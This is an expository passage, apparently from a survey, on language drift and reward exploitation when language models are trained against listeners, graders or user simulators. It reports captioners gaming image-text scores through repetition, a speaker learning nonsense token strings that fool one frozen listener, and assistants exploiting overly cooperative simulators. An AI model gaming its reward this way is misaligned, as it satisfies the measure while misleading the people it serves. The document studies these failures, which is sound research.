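An image-text score is often too coarse to detect a single wrong word. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 captions with altered copies and found that the alterations lowered the median CLIP cosine only from 0.303 to 0.294. For 43% of the pairs the score did not change, because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens and the alteration came later. On the CLIP-S scale, the median fell by about 0.02, whereas the captioner that learned to repeat itself had raised its score by about 0.10. This comparison is rough because the captions in the two experiments were very different in length, but it suggests that a captioner can gain far more from meaningless repetition than it loses by getting a detail wrong.

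The grounding model also has to capture what the whole caption means. If it treats a caption as a bag of words, it will give "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog" nearly the same score, so an agent could reverse the meaning of such sentences with almost no penalty.

Much of what people write about cannot be checked against a picture. A photograph can show whether a jacket is black, but not why its owner bought it or what price he would accept for it. Similarly, when a large language model writes "2 - 25 = 23" in its reasoning, a calculator could catch the error, but most steps in an argument have no comparable check. When a message mixes visible and invisible content, a grounding reward reinforces only the visible part. The shift from "musical" to "red" in the captions of Dessì and colleagues is what one would expect from such a reward.

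A grounding reward also doesn't constrain how an agent uses a true caption. If the score depends only on the message and the target picture, two captions that fit the picture equally well earn the same reward, so the speaker can choose between them for any reason. With six true captions available, the choice could carry up to $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, which is more than the one bit a listener needs to pick between two pictures. "Mike has a hat", sent when Mike has a hat in both pictures, is true of the target and would pass. A retrieval model would give it a lower score only if the comparison set included the actual distractor, which would bring the probability of the target to about one half. The retrieval model would then serve as a listener with frozen weights.

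## What does a fixed listener catch, and what does it miss?

A frozen listener cannot learn new meanings for words, so a speaker that changes what its words mean loses reward. Suppose the listener in the "dog" and "cat" game learned English from human captions and responds correctly to either word 95% of the time. The game gives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A speaker that uses the right word 95% of the time then gets an average reward of 0.81, and one that has swapped the two words gets −0.81. In joint training, the listener can learn the swap too, and the loss disappears. With a frozen listener, the swap always lowers the average reward by 1.62, about six times the reduction from a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1.

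Freezing one agent also changes the outcome of the two-button game. With the executor's value $\theta_E$ held constant, only one equation remains:

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac12$$

An instructor that starts at 0.2 with an executor frozen at 0.7 improves steadily until it always names the correct button. When both agents learned, the same pair ended with their words reversed. But the reversed pair had a perfect score, whereas the pair with the frozen executor can succeed only 70% of the time, because the executor still presses the wrong button the rest of the time. The instructor also adapts to the executor's misunderstandings, so with an executor frozen at 0.3 it would learn the reversed meanings.

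In a referential game, the listener receives both the target picture and a distractor, so a true sentence that fits both, such as "Mike has a hat", earns about zero reward on average. A fixed listener therefore rewards a speaker for choosing details that distinguish the target, which the other two checks usually do not.

### Errors and word order

A fixed listener is reliable only for messages like those it was trained on. The speaker's training rewards any message that makes the listener choose the right picture, even one that no person would write. The speaker can therefore learn to send an odd string that happens to work on this particular listener. Image-recognition researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

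Grammar is a separate problem, because a listener can often identify a picture without it. Take a listener that represents a message by adding up one list of numbers for each word. In a game with two pictures, the probability that it picks the target is

$$L(t\mid m)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k (u_t-u_d)\cdot e(m_k)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u_t$ and $u_d$ represent the target and the distractor, and $e(m_k)$ represents the $k$-th word. The order of the words makes no difference, so "hat a has Mike" earns exactly as much as "Mike has a hat".

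Repetition can even increase the speaker's reward. If "tent" adds 1 to the sum, sending it once gives the target a probability of 73%, and sending it five times gives 99%. A speaker rewarded for the listener's confidence would therefore learn to repeat itself. If the reward depends only on which picture the listener picks, repetition doesn't increase the reward and usually doesn't reduce it.

The listeners in the experiments below are recurrent networks, which process words in order and could in principle respond to grammar. But like the retrieval model in the translation game, they learned only from well-formed captions, so nothing in their training taught them to score a message lower for broken English.

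### The picture game with a fixed listener

Lazaridou and colleagues trained their fixed listener to pick the target picture from the human caption that best separated it from the distractor. For each pair, a simple program chose the target caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. They then froze the listener and used it first to judge, but not reward, speakers that had trained with joint listeners. Later they used it to reward four of the speakers in a new round of training. The table gives success rates on the hard pairs.

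| Speaker | Joint training: fixed listener | Joint training: people | Fixed-listener training: fixed listener | Fixed-listener training: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multitask, caption weight 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Product of experts, caption weight 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Noisy channel | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

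The fixed listener's judgments agreed well with people's. Lazaridou and colleagues found a significant difference between its scores for messages that people had understood and its scores for messages that they had not ($p<0.005$). Across the 13 speakers that both the fixed listener and people judged, the correlation between the two success rates is 0.84. The corresponding correlation for the joint listeners is −0.19.

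The fixed listener's results matched people's less closely once it became the source of reward. Averaged over the four speakers, the listener's success rate rose by 7 points compared with joint training, but people's rose by only 2. In the clearest case, the multitask speaker, the listener and people both succeeded 71% of the time before the speaker trained on the fixed listener. Afterwards, the listener succeeded 80% of the time and people 68%. The speaker had evidently learned something about this listener that did not help people.

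Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the fixed listener gives better results for the weaker speakers. The speaker with the KL penalty did gain six points with people, but the multitask speaker, also one of the weaker ones, lost three. If each figure rests on 400 human judgements, as in their main test, none of the four changes is clearly larger than chance would produce. Both speakers also scored below the plain captioning model's 0.78, so people would have done better with captions from a speaker that had never trained on the game.

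The listener's own mistakes probably account for part of the gap. When it received true human captions chosen at random, it picked the right picture 72% of the time, compared with 81% for people. Training a speaker with this listener therefore discourages some descriptions that people would understand.

This experiment does not show how much grammar a fixed listener alone preserves, since all four speakers also had some form of language-model prior. Lazaridou and colleagues did not retrain the speaker that had produced "camping camping", and for the speakers they retrained, they report only success rates, not fluency.

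### A listener that is too confident

Wang and colleagues tested a fixed listener without any language-model prior. Their game uses ShapeWorld, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with one target and two distractors, so a random guess succeeds 33% of the time. They first trained listeners on ShapeWorld captions such as "blue circle" and froze them. A speaker then learned to send messages of up to ten tokens by minimising

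$$-\log L(t\mid \hat u)$$

where $\hat u$ is the speaker's message and $L(t\mid\hat u)$ is the probability that the frozen listener gives to the target. The reward therefore depends on how confident the listener is, as well as on whether it is right.

They trained some speakers with only the 15 tokens that ShapeWorld captions use, and others with all 51,000 or so GPT-2 tokens. They then tested each speaker with a held-out listener, which had learned from different ShapeWorld games and had not been used to reward the speaker. The figures are averages over ten runs.

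| Vocabulary | Training listener, training games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, new games | Tokens that ShapeWorld captions use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker did very well with its own listener, even in new games, but hardly better than chance with any other listener. Almost none of its tokens related to shapes or colours. Mutual adaptation can't explain this, because the listener's weights never changed.

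With the small vocabulary, success still fell by ten points when the listener changed. The speaker could use only relevant words, but it evidently used some of them in ways that suited one listener better than another.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the listener's overconfidence. A listener that has learned only from captions about shapes should give each of the three pictures a probability of about one third when it receives a string of unrelated tokens, but it often gives nearly all the probability to one picture. The speaker then only needs to find strings for which that picture is the target.

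With 51,000 tokens and ten positions, there are about $10^{47}$ possible messages to search, and only about $10^{12}$ of them consist entirely of ShapeWorld tokens. Most of the other tokens never appeared in the listener's training, so the numbers that represent them had probably stayed close to their random starting values. This would also explain why the strings failed with a different listener, which started from different random values.

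Wang and colleagues made the search easier by training with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces each discrete token with a smooth approximation. The training program can then calculate how a small change in each token would affect the listener's answer. A speaker trained with REINFORCE receives only a reward for each finished message and has to find such strings by trial and error. A speaker that begins with good English would also start with messages that the listener handles well. Both differences suggest that the collapse would be slower in a typical language agent, although Wang and colleagues did not test one.

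### Why several listeners help

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to train the speaker with an ensemble, a group of listeners whose probabilities are averaged:

$$L(t\mid u)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L^{j}(t\mid u)$$

Each listener starts from different random weights and learns from a different part of the data. All of them reach at least 92% accuracy on ordinary captions, so they mostly agree about those, but there is no reason for them to agree about a string of unrelated tokens.

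A made-up example shows how adding listeners changes the reward. Suppose every listener gives the target a probability of 0.92 after reading a plain caption. After reading a nonsense string, one listener gives it 0.98 and the others average one third. With only that one listener, the loss is 0.08 for the caption and 0.02 for the nonsense, so training favours the nonsense. With 30 listeners, the average probability for the nonsense falls to 0.35 and its loss rises to 1.04. A string could then do better than the caption only if nearly all the listeners gave the target a high probability.

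Wang and colleagues also tried dropout, which takes less compute and makes many versions of a single listener by randomly switching off 10% of its units. This did not help, even when they switched off 20% or 30%, which they found somewhat surprising. A plausible reason is that the versions share one set of weights, so they also share most of its accidental responses to unfamiliar tokens, and averaging the versions doesn't remove those responses.

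Wang and colleagues compared the methods by measuring the entropy of each listener's choice, which is highest when all three pictures are equally likely. They tested real captions, messages from a speaker trained with an ensemble, and messages from a speaker trained with a single listener. The messages from the speaker trained with a single listener contained no relevant tokens, but the single listener and the dropout version were still very confident in their choices. The ensemble was much less confident.

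This comparison may exaggerate how overconfident the single listener is in general, because the messages came from a speaker that had learned to make a single listener confident. Random tokens would have been a fairer test of how the listener handles unfamiliar input. But for training a speaker, the relevant strings are the ones a speaker will find.

As the ensemble grew from one listener to 30, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed. The share of relevant tokens rose from 1% to 48.4%, with a standard error of about 12 points, so about half were still irrelevant.

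The results on a second measure were more mixed. Wang and colleagues measured how far each message was from the true caption using GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses are close together. Summed over all the words in a message, the average distance was 13.0 for the speaker trained with one listener and 10.4 for the speaker trained with 30. But repeated words inflate the sum, and for the first word alone the distances were nearly the same, at 8.7 and 8.5.

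Neither measure tests whether a message describes its target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "red green shape" counts as fully relevant even if it describes the picture poorly. They also note that the ensemble-trained speakers tended to repeat the relevant words. Adding listeners makes it harder for a speaker to exploit any one listener's errors, but it does not make the ensemble sensitive to grammar if no listener in it is.

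### Is this semantic drift?

Wang and colleagues call the failure semantic drift, and a person who received these messages would not know which shape they meant. But the speaker had no English to drift from, because it learned only from the listener's responses, without any captions to imitate. The listener's understanding did not change either. When an agent writes "punk" for a child, a word that had one meaning has acquired another, whereas most of the tokens in the ShapeWorld experiment never had a learned meaning for the listener.

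The failure resembles reward-exploiting repetition. Sullivan and Koller accept that such repetition is language drift in the narrowest sense, but they exclude it and study only new usage that is internally coherent. The ShapeWorld speaker must have used its tokens fairly consistently to succeed in 94% of new games with its own listener, so its usage was at least partly coherent.

The messages are probably best described as adversarial examples that work as a private code. This description affects the choice of remedy. Freezing the listener prevents the kind of semantic drift in which two partners change a word's meaning together, but it could not prevent this failure because the listener was already frozen. Counting relevant words would detect the problem immediately.

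### Simulated users

Developers now use frozen listeners on a much larger scale. To train an assistant for long conversations, they often pair it with a user simulator, a language model that writes the human's side and usually stays frozen while the assistant learns. Unlike in a guessing game, the reward often comes from something other than the listener, such as a model that grades the conversation or a program that checks the result. A change in the assistant's language then reduces the reward only if it makes the conversation go worse or lowers the grade.

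*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) varied the simulator used to train a 3-billion-parameter assistant and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulator was an ordinary assistant model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two other language models graded the assistant's conversations from 0 to 10.

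Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to work on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human data won 58.1%.

They also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with, and rescaled the grades to 0 to 100. With the role-playing simulator, the two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7. With a held-out simulator trained on later WildChat conversations, the role-play-trained assistant scored 73.0 and the other scored 82.8. Testing with the role-playing simulator alone would therefore have missed the role-play-trained assistant's weakness.

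But even the held-out simulator overstated the improvement. With it, the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points above the untrained assistant's 61.1, while people saw almost no improvement. The tasks differed, which may explain some of the gap. The same graders scored the assistants in training and in this test, so an assistant that had learned to get high scores from them would do well with any simulator.

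More direct evidence that agents exploit simulators comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, a separate group from the one that ran the ShapeWorld experiment. They report that simulators based only on instructions tend to accept wrong answers and to reveal the correct answer too early, and that assistants learn to take advantage of this. They prove an upper limit on how far an agent's expected reward with a simulator can differ from its reward with real users:

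$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)|\leq R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here $H$ is the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward at any turn, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's replies differ from real users' replies at turn $i$. If $\delta_i$ is the same at every turn, the limit grows with the square of $H$. In their experiments, however, the reward comes only at the end, so only the last turn contributes to the gap. By the same reasoning, the limit then grows in proportion to $H$.

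The formula applies to an agent that is not changing. Training can increase $\delta_i$, because $\delta_i$ depends on the conversations the agent produces. If some unusual messages draw unrealistic replies that lead to more reward, the agent will learn to send them. The ShapeWorld speaker did much the same with its listener.

In their experiments, an assistant with 4 billion parameters helped a simulated user edit documents or solve mathematics problems. Training with an instructed simulator lowered the editing score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with a calibrated one raised it to 34.6. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.3% with the instructed simulator and to 91.5% with the calibrated one. The editing score is BLEU, computed between the finished document and a target document, so it measures success at the task, not drift in the assistant's messages.

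The fall in the editing score is consistent with exploitation, but not quite with the kind that Wang, Yuan and colleagues emphasise, in which an assistant earns undeserved reward by getting the simulator to agree with it. The reward in their experiments depends on the final document or answer, so agreement alone earns none. An assistant could instead benefit from a simulator that reveals the answer, and then do worse with one that doesn't. The calibrated simulator is also less human than its description suggests, because its training conversations came from a larger language model playing the user.

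In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a user simulator from human data and measured how much an unrealistic simulated user changes an agent's success rate. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users. It completed between 82% and 84% when leading commercial models played the user, which suggests that those models are far more cooperative than people.

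The MIMESIS simulator learned from human conversations and from people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. Further training rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing their requirements partway through or refusing to clarify what they want. Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and used it to train an agent. With nine simulators not used in its training, this agent averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The first agent scored higher with all nine. A version that also learned from notes based on the simulator's reactions reached 31.1.

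All nine test users were language models, so these scores do not show how much better the agent would be with people. The main results of all three studies measure success, preference or length, not whether the trained assistant's words still mean what they meant before. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues did comment on the role-play-trained assistant's language, but they criticized its style, often saying that it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

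### A listener based on where people look

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) made their listener more human in a different way. Their speaker, the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model Molmo, describes an object in a photograph for the listener to find. Wright and Suhr trained the listener on about 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements as they looked at a photograph and heard something in it described. For each word of a new description, the listener predicts where a person would look next.

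This allows the reward to differ from word to word. In one version, a word earns

$$r_t=\frac{d(g_{t-1},b)-d(g_t,b)}{d(g_0,b)}$$

where $g_t$ is the predicted point of gaze after word $t$, $b$ is the box around the object and $d$ is the distance between them. A word that brings the gaze closer to the object earns a positive reward, and a word that leaves the gaze where it was earns nothing. A reward for the whole message would reinforce padding as well.

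For comparison, they trained other speakers with an ordinary frozen copy of Molmo as the listener. People then heard descriptions from each speaker and clicked on the object they thought the speaker meant.

| Speaker | Success with people | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Gaze listener, reward for each word's progress | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Gaze listener, reward if the gaze ever reaches the object | 80.0% | 9.5 |
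| Ordinary listener, reward for each word's progress | 73.9% | 4.4 |
| Ordinary listener, reward for final success | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Human-written descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 |

Wright and Suhr's summary combines results from different speakers when it reports a rise in success to 80.0% and a fall in length to 4.0 words. The speaker that used four words was no more successful than the original model.

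The ordinary frozen listener produced the largest gain with people, nearly 11 points. This is much better evidence for fixed listeners than the 2020 picture game provides. The descriptions became longer, but a penalty on length may fix that. When Wright and Suhr added one, the average length fell to 9.5 words and success with a machine listener barely changed. They did not test that version with people.

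The gaze listener seems to have helped more with intelligibility. The two speakers rewarded for each word's progress wrote descriptions of similar length and did about equally well with a held-out machine listener. With people, the speaker trained with the ordinary listener did 1.6 points worse, which could be chance. But people who heard its descriptions asked to see the text 9% of the time, compared with 4% for the gaze-trained speaker, so its descriptions were evidently harder to follow. Wright and Suhr point out that the ordinary listener can interpret coordinates, which mean very little to a person looking at a photograph. A fixed listener keeps the speaker to language the listener can interpret, which may include much that people can't if the listener was trained on more than human descriptions.

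The speakers still needed a language-model prior even when the listener was fitted to human behaviour, and all of them were trained with a KL penalty. When Wright and Suhr removed the penalty from one of the gaze-trained speakers, the reward eventually rose higher than it had with the penalty, but the descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and performance with a held-out machine listener got worse. One possible reason is that every eye-movement recording came from a person who had successfully found the object. The training data had no examples of what people do when a description fails, so the listener may have learned to find the object too easily from very short descriptions.

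## Can a fluent and true message still carry a private meaning?

In the picture game, most of the speakers that people misunderstood had also lost some grammar or started to misdescribe pictures. To find out whether pragmatic drift can occur on its own, Lazaridou and colleagues ran an experiment in which the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was therefore ordinary English and, unless a captioner had made a mistake, true of the target. Only the speaker's choice of caption and its partner's interpretation of that choice could change.

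The speaker was the product-of-experts reranker, trained with a joint listener. Each agent has an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Both encoders had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. Lazaridou and colleagues normally froze both during reward training, and froze the listener's to prevent extra drift. In this experiment they unfroze the speaker's encoder, and then both.

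| Parts trained on the game, besides the listener's other layers | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's image encoder | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both image encoders | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The joint listener did worse than people at first but better than them by the end. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the two agents had formed their own conventions. Their example is the round in which the message "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures.

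### How "Mike has a hat" can pick out one picture

Suppose two captions, "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny is smiling", are both true of two pictures, one slightly darker than the other. The agents could settle on using the hat caption for the darker picture and the smiling caption for the lighter one. The listener would then always pick the right picture, while a person who knew only English would pick it half the time.

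Such a rule can arise without the agents planning it. Let $q_S$ be the probability that the speaker's caption follows the rule, and $q_L$ the probability that the listener's choice does. Under the same simplifying assumptions as in the two-button game, these values change as the agents' values did there. In that game, the agents' knowledge of English could start both values well above one half and keep the words' meanings in place. Here, English gives no reason to connect hats with dark pictures, so both values start near one half. If both start at 0.52, they grow to 1, but if both start at 0.48, they fall to 0, which gives an equally good code with the captions swapped.

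A language-model prior does almost nothing to prevent this code. Suppose the frozen captioning model gives each of the two captions a probability of one half. A speaker that always follows the rule then incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\ln2$, or about 0.07 with the weight of 0.1 that Lazaridou and colleagues used elsewhere, while its average reward rises from 0 to 1. A speaker that always chose the more informative of two true captions would incur the same penalty, so a penalty large enough to prevent the code would also prevent useful choices.

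Lazaridou and colleagues guess that their agents may have agreed to use the caption to mean either that Mike has a yellow hat or that the target picture has less intense pixels. The first meaning would be close to semantic drift, because "hat" would have narrowed to "yellow hat", although the sentence would still be true of the target. The second has nothing to do with hats, and a person could discover it only by comparing many rounds.

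The guess about pixels would help explain why unfreezing the encoders made a difference. A network doesn't need to encode overall brightness to recognise objects, because lighting doesn't change what an object is. Training the encoder on the reward can make such details easier for the agents to use.

However, the example is weak evidence on its own, because Lazaridou and colleagues report one such round, and a listener with no private convention would pick the right picture half the time when a caption fits both. A better test would be the joint listener's success rate over all rounds in which the caption fitted both pictures. That rate should be close to 50% if the agents had no convention and no other clue.

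The overall scores give a rough estimate of how often the joint listener was right when a caption fitted two pictures. In the last row of the table, people were wrong in 12% of rounds. If all their errors were unlucky guesses between two pictures that both fitted, about 24% of the captions were ambiguous. The joint listener was wrong in 4% of rounds, so in every 100 rounds it must have been right in at least 20 of the 24 ambiguous ones, or 83%. This is far above chance, but people also make careless errors, and each one lowers the number of ambiguous rounds that the listener must have got right.

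### How much did people's understanding fall?

The gap between the joint listener and people grew by 12 points, from −0.04 to +0.08. Eight of those points came from the joint listener getting better, and four came from people doing worse.

Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements for each speaker in their main test but do not give a number for this experiment. If it also had 400 independent judgements per row, the standard error of the human fall is

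$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{400}+\frac{0.88\times0.12}{400}}\approx0.021$$

The fall of 0.04 is then about 1.9 standard errors, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With only 50 judgements per row, as in their preliminary test of the game, it would be 0.7 standard errors, which is very weak evidence. But their main results give people a success rate of 0.93, not 0.92, with what appears to be the same speaker as in the first row, and a fall from 0.93 would be 2.4 standard errors.

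The joint listener's improvement is much more secure. It played 1,000 hard pairs, so a rise from 0.88 to 0.96 is more than six standard errors. That calculation accounts only for chance in which pairs were tested. Lazaridou and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if they retrained the agents.

Even in the worst condition, people scored 0.88, compared with 0.81 for true captions drawn at random. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors if both figures rest on 400 judgements. So the reward had taught the speaker a good deal about which details are worth mentioning, and most of this was as useful to people as to the joint listener. If the speaker had acquired a private code, it was using that code alongside ordinary, informative English.

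### What does the gap measure?

Lazaridou and colleagues use the difference between the two success rates as a general proxy for pragmatic drift:

$$\Delta=\text{success with joint listener}-\text{success with people}$$

The largest gap in their study came from a speaker that learned from reward alone and never learned English. It sent strings of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100. On hard pairs, the listener trained with it succeeded 98% of the time and people succeeded 50% of the time, a gap of 0.48. People failed because the messages were meaningless to them, so a large gap does not show which kind of drift caused it. The true-caption experiment avoids this problem by ruling out syntactic and semantic drift in advance.

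A gap can also change when the speaker has no conventions. Lazaridou and colleagues tested two programs that have no trainable weights and choose among the human captions by a fixed rule.

| How the speaker chooses a human caption | Joint listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.74 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| Fewest words in common with the distractor's captions | 0.73 | 0.87 | −0.14 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.10 |
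| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

All four gaps are negative because people generally understand true captions better than these listeners do. Changing the fixed rule from random choice to least word overlap moved the gap by seven points, because the better captions helped people but not the listener. A gap of zero is therefore not a natural dividing line between agents with and without a private code. A listener that sees poorly but has learned a code could do as well as a person who sees clearly but hasn't learned it.

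Similarly, a listener can overtake people because its perception has improved. The encoders had learned from photographs, but the game uses cartoons. When the reward could change the listener's encoder, the listener may have become better at seeing what was in the cartoons, such as the expression on Jenny's face. This could explain the second half of its improvement, from 0.92 to 0.96, without any private convention.

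It cannot so easily account for the first half, because the listener's encoder was still frozen when the listener's success rose from 0.88 to 0.92. The speaker's encoder had changed, so the speaker may have been choosing captions more carefully. If those captions had been more informative in the ordinary sense, people should have scored higher too, but their score fell from 0.92 to 0.90. The speaker was evidently adapting to this particular listener, but it may only have learned the listener's weaknesses. If the listener was bad at recognising facial expressions, for example, a speaker that avoided mentioning them would raise the listener's success and might slightly lower people's, while still using every word in its ordinary sense.

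In their main comparison, Lazaridou and colleagues also mixed messages from several speakers in each session so that the human judges would not adapt to any one of them, whereas the joint listener had adapted to a single speaker throughout its training. Mixing speakers is the right way to find out what an outsider would understand, but a gap between the judges' and the listener's results may reflect habits that a person would pick up after a few rounds.

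### An inference that needs no agreement

A listener can sometimes get more from a true sentence than its literal content by considering what else the speaker could have said. The Rational Speech Act framework is a mathematical model of this kind of reasoning. It starts with a literal listener that treats every picture a message fits as equally likely. The speaker prefers messages that would lead this literal listener to the target, and a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

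$$L_0(t\mid m)=\frac{T(m,t)}{\sum_{t'}T(m,t')},\qquad S(m\mid t)\propto L_0(t\mid m)^{\alpha},\qquad L_1(t\mid m)\propto S(m\mid t)$$

Here $T(m,t)$ is 1 if message $m$ is true of picture $t$ and 0 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker prefers informative messages. The last formula assumes that each picture is equally likely to be the target.

Suppose Mike has a hat in both pictures, but Jenny has a ball only in the second. The speaker can say "Mike has a hat" or "Jenny has a ball". The hat caption leaves the pictures equally likely for the literal listener, while the ball caption identifies the second picture with certainty.

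If the first picture is the target, the speaker has to mention the hat, because the ball caption would be false. If the second is the target, both captions are true, and with $\alpha=1$ the speaker weights them in the ratio of one half to one. It therefore mentions the hat a third of the time and the ball two thirds of the time. A pragmatic listener who reads "Mike has a hat" concludes that the first picture is the target with probability

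$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac13}=\frac34$$

With $\alpha=4$, the speaker would mention the hat in only one of every 17 rounds where the second picture was the target, and the listener's confidence would rise to 94%. The sentence is true of both pictures, but the listener favors the first because a helpful speaker would probably have mentioned the ball if the second were the target.

Two strangers could do this if they both knew which captions were available. But the people in the experiment saw only one caption, not the others the speaker could have sent. The joint listener didn't see the alternatives either, but over many rounds it could learn what the speaker usually said about pictures with a ball in them. It could then do better than people by making a reasonable inference from experience they lacked.

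In the model, this kind of reasoning is not always enough. In the example with the hat and Jenny's smile, both captions are true of both pictures, so the literal listener assigns each picture a probability of one half after either caption. The speaker therefore has no reason to prefer one caption, and the pragmatic listener also stays at one half. Further rounds of reasoning about each other would change nothing. If a joint listener does much better than chance in such cases, it must be using something besides the truth of the captions and the assumption that the speaker is trying to be informative.

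Lazaridou and colleagues point out that their noisy-channel reranker is closely related to a Rational Speech Act speaker. The usual Rational Speech Act model assumes that the speaker knows how the listener interprets words, whereas the reranker has to learn this from the reward. If its listener interprets words in unusual ways, the reranker will learn to choose messages that suit that listener.

### Models that understand each other without training together

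Private conventions come from training together, so something else must explain why one model's text works better for another model than for people when the two models have never trained together. Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) report an early example in *Communication breakdown*. They gave captions from a neural captioner to a separate network that retrieves pictures from text, using distractors nearly identical to the targets. The network did much better with these captions than with human ones, although the human writers had known about the distractors and the captioner had not. People who tried to find the pictures from the captioner's text did hardly better than chance.

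The captioner's text resembled English, and the two networks had not been rewarded for working together. They may have learned similar associations between words and images from similar data, or the captions may have mentioned features that the retrieval network detects and people overlook. In either case, networks can share an unusual use of English without having been trained to coordinate.

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, directly compared people with current models that accept both images and text. GPT-4o described one of ten invented flags, and a receiver had to pick it out. The models received instructions but no further training, so the sender and receiver never adapted their weights to each other.

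When the sender used up to five words of ordinary English, a GPT-4o receiver found the right flag 97% of the time, and 15 human participants averaged 85%. In another condition, the sender made up a compact vocabulary for the ten flags and described the target in one word. The GPT-4o receiver scored 71% and the people 43%, without having seen the vocabulary. In a third condition, designed to make the descriptions harder for outsiders to follow, the GPT-4o receiver scored 53% and the people 31%.

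In ordinary English, the model outscored people by 12 points. That lead is larger than the eight-point gap in the true-caption experiment, and co-training cannot explain any of it. With so few participants, the human averages could be off by several points, but the result shows that a jointly trained listener's lead over people is not enough evidence that it shares a private meaning with the speaker.

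The other models' scores help show whether GPT-4o outscored people because of general skill at the task or because of its similarity to the sender. In ordinary English, a receiver from another company scored 93%, nearly as high as GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's lead over people there probably reflects skill or patience at comparing flags. When the descriptions were single invented words, GPT-4o reached 71% and no other model got above 48%. A receiver identical to the sender evidently had a large advantage in guessing what a new word meant. Carmeli and colleagues mention both explanations without choosing between them.

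Some of the invented words were easy to interpret, such as "Lionblade" for a real flag that shows a lion holding a sword. When the model had to describe pictures in one word, without being told to invent a vocabulary, it produced "Surfdog" for a photograph but also "blorple" for a flag. A stranger could probably guess what "Surfdog" referred to but could not guess "blorple".

None of this is language drift, since the models' weights did not change. The people were also at a disadvantage because they had no glossary of the compact vocabulary, which would have been easy to provide. A GPT-4o receiver that knew about the vocabulary did better than one that didn't, by roughly 10 to 15 points on flags and 30 to 40 on pictures of geometric objects. A follow-up study could give people the same glossary and measure how much of their deficit remains.

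### Names that people agree on

When two people refer to the same object repeatedly, they tend to settle on one description and one way of looking at the object, and then keep to it. Psychologists call these conventions conceptual pacts, a term from 1996 work by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, notes that word choice varies a great deal between conversations but very little within one.

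These agreements are partly tied to the person one made them with. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), participants worked with a speaker who was secretly part of the research team, and the two settled on a name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the original speaker or a new one asked for the object, using either that name or a different one, such as "the silver pipe". Participants found the object equally quickly whichever speaker used the old name. They were slower to look at the object when the original speaker used a different name than when the new speaker did.

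A likely reason is that people expect a partner to keep using an agreed name unless the partner means something else. A newcomer has made no such agreement, so a different name from them doesn't suggest a different object.

This pact is private in a weaker sense than the joint listener's supposed use of "Mike has a hat". Both names describe the object, so someone who had missed the conversation could still find it from "the silver pipe". Only the expectation that one partner will keep to one description is private to the two of them.

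Some human conventions are harder for outsiders to understand. Psychologists often study them with tangrams, abstract figures that are made of simple geometric shapes and have no standard names. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs of people played a guessing game with ten tangrams. Before and after the game, each person also described 20 other tangrams alone. The comparison showed that a pair's conventions carried over to these figures, which they had not discussed. A pair therefore seems to acquire a general way of describing figures, in addition to a list of agreed names.

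Different pairs also settle on different names for the same tangram. A stranger who read only the last few messages of a game might do much worse than the original partner. By the measure of Lazaridou and colleagues, that gap would look like pragmatic drift between two people. So a partner's advantage over an outsider is a normal result of conversation and not necessarily a fault.

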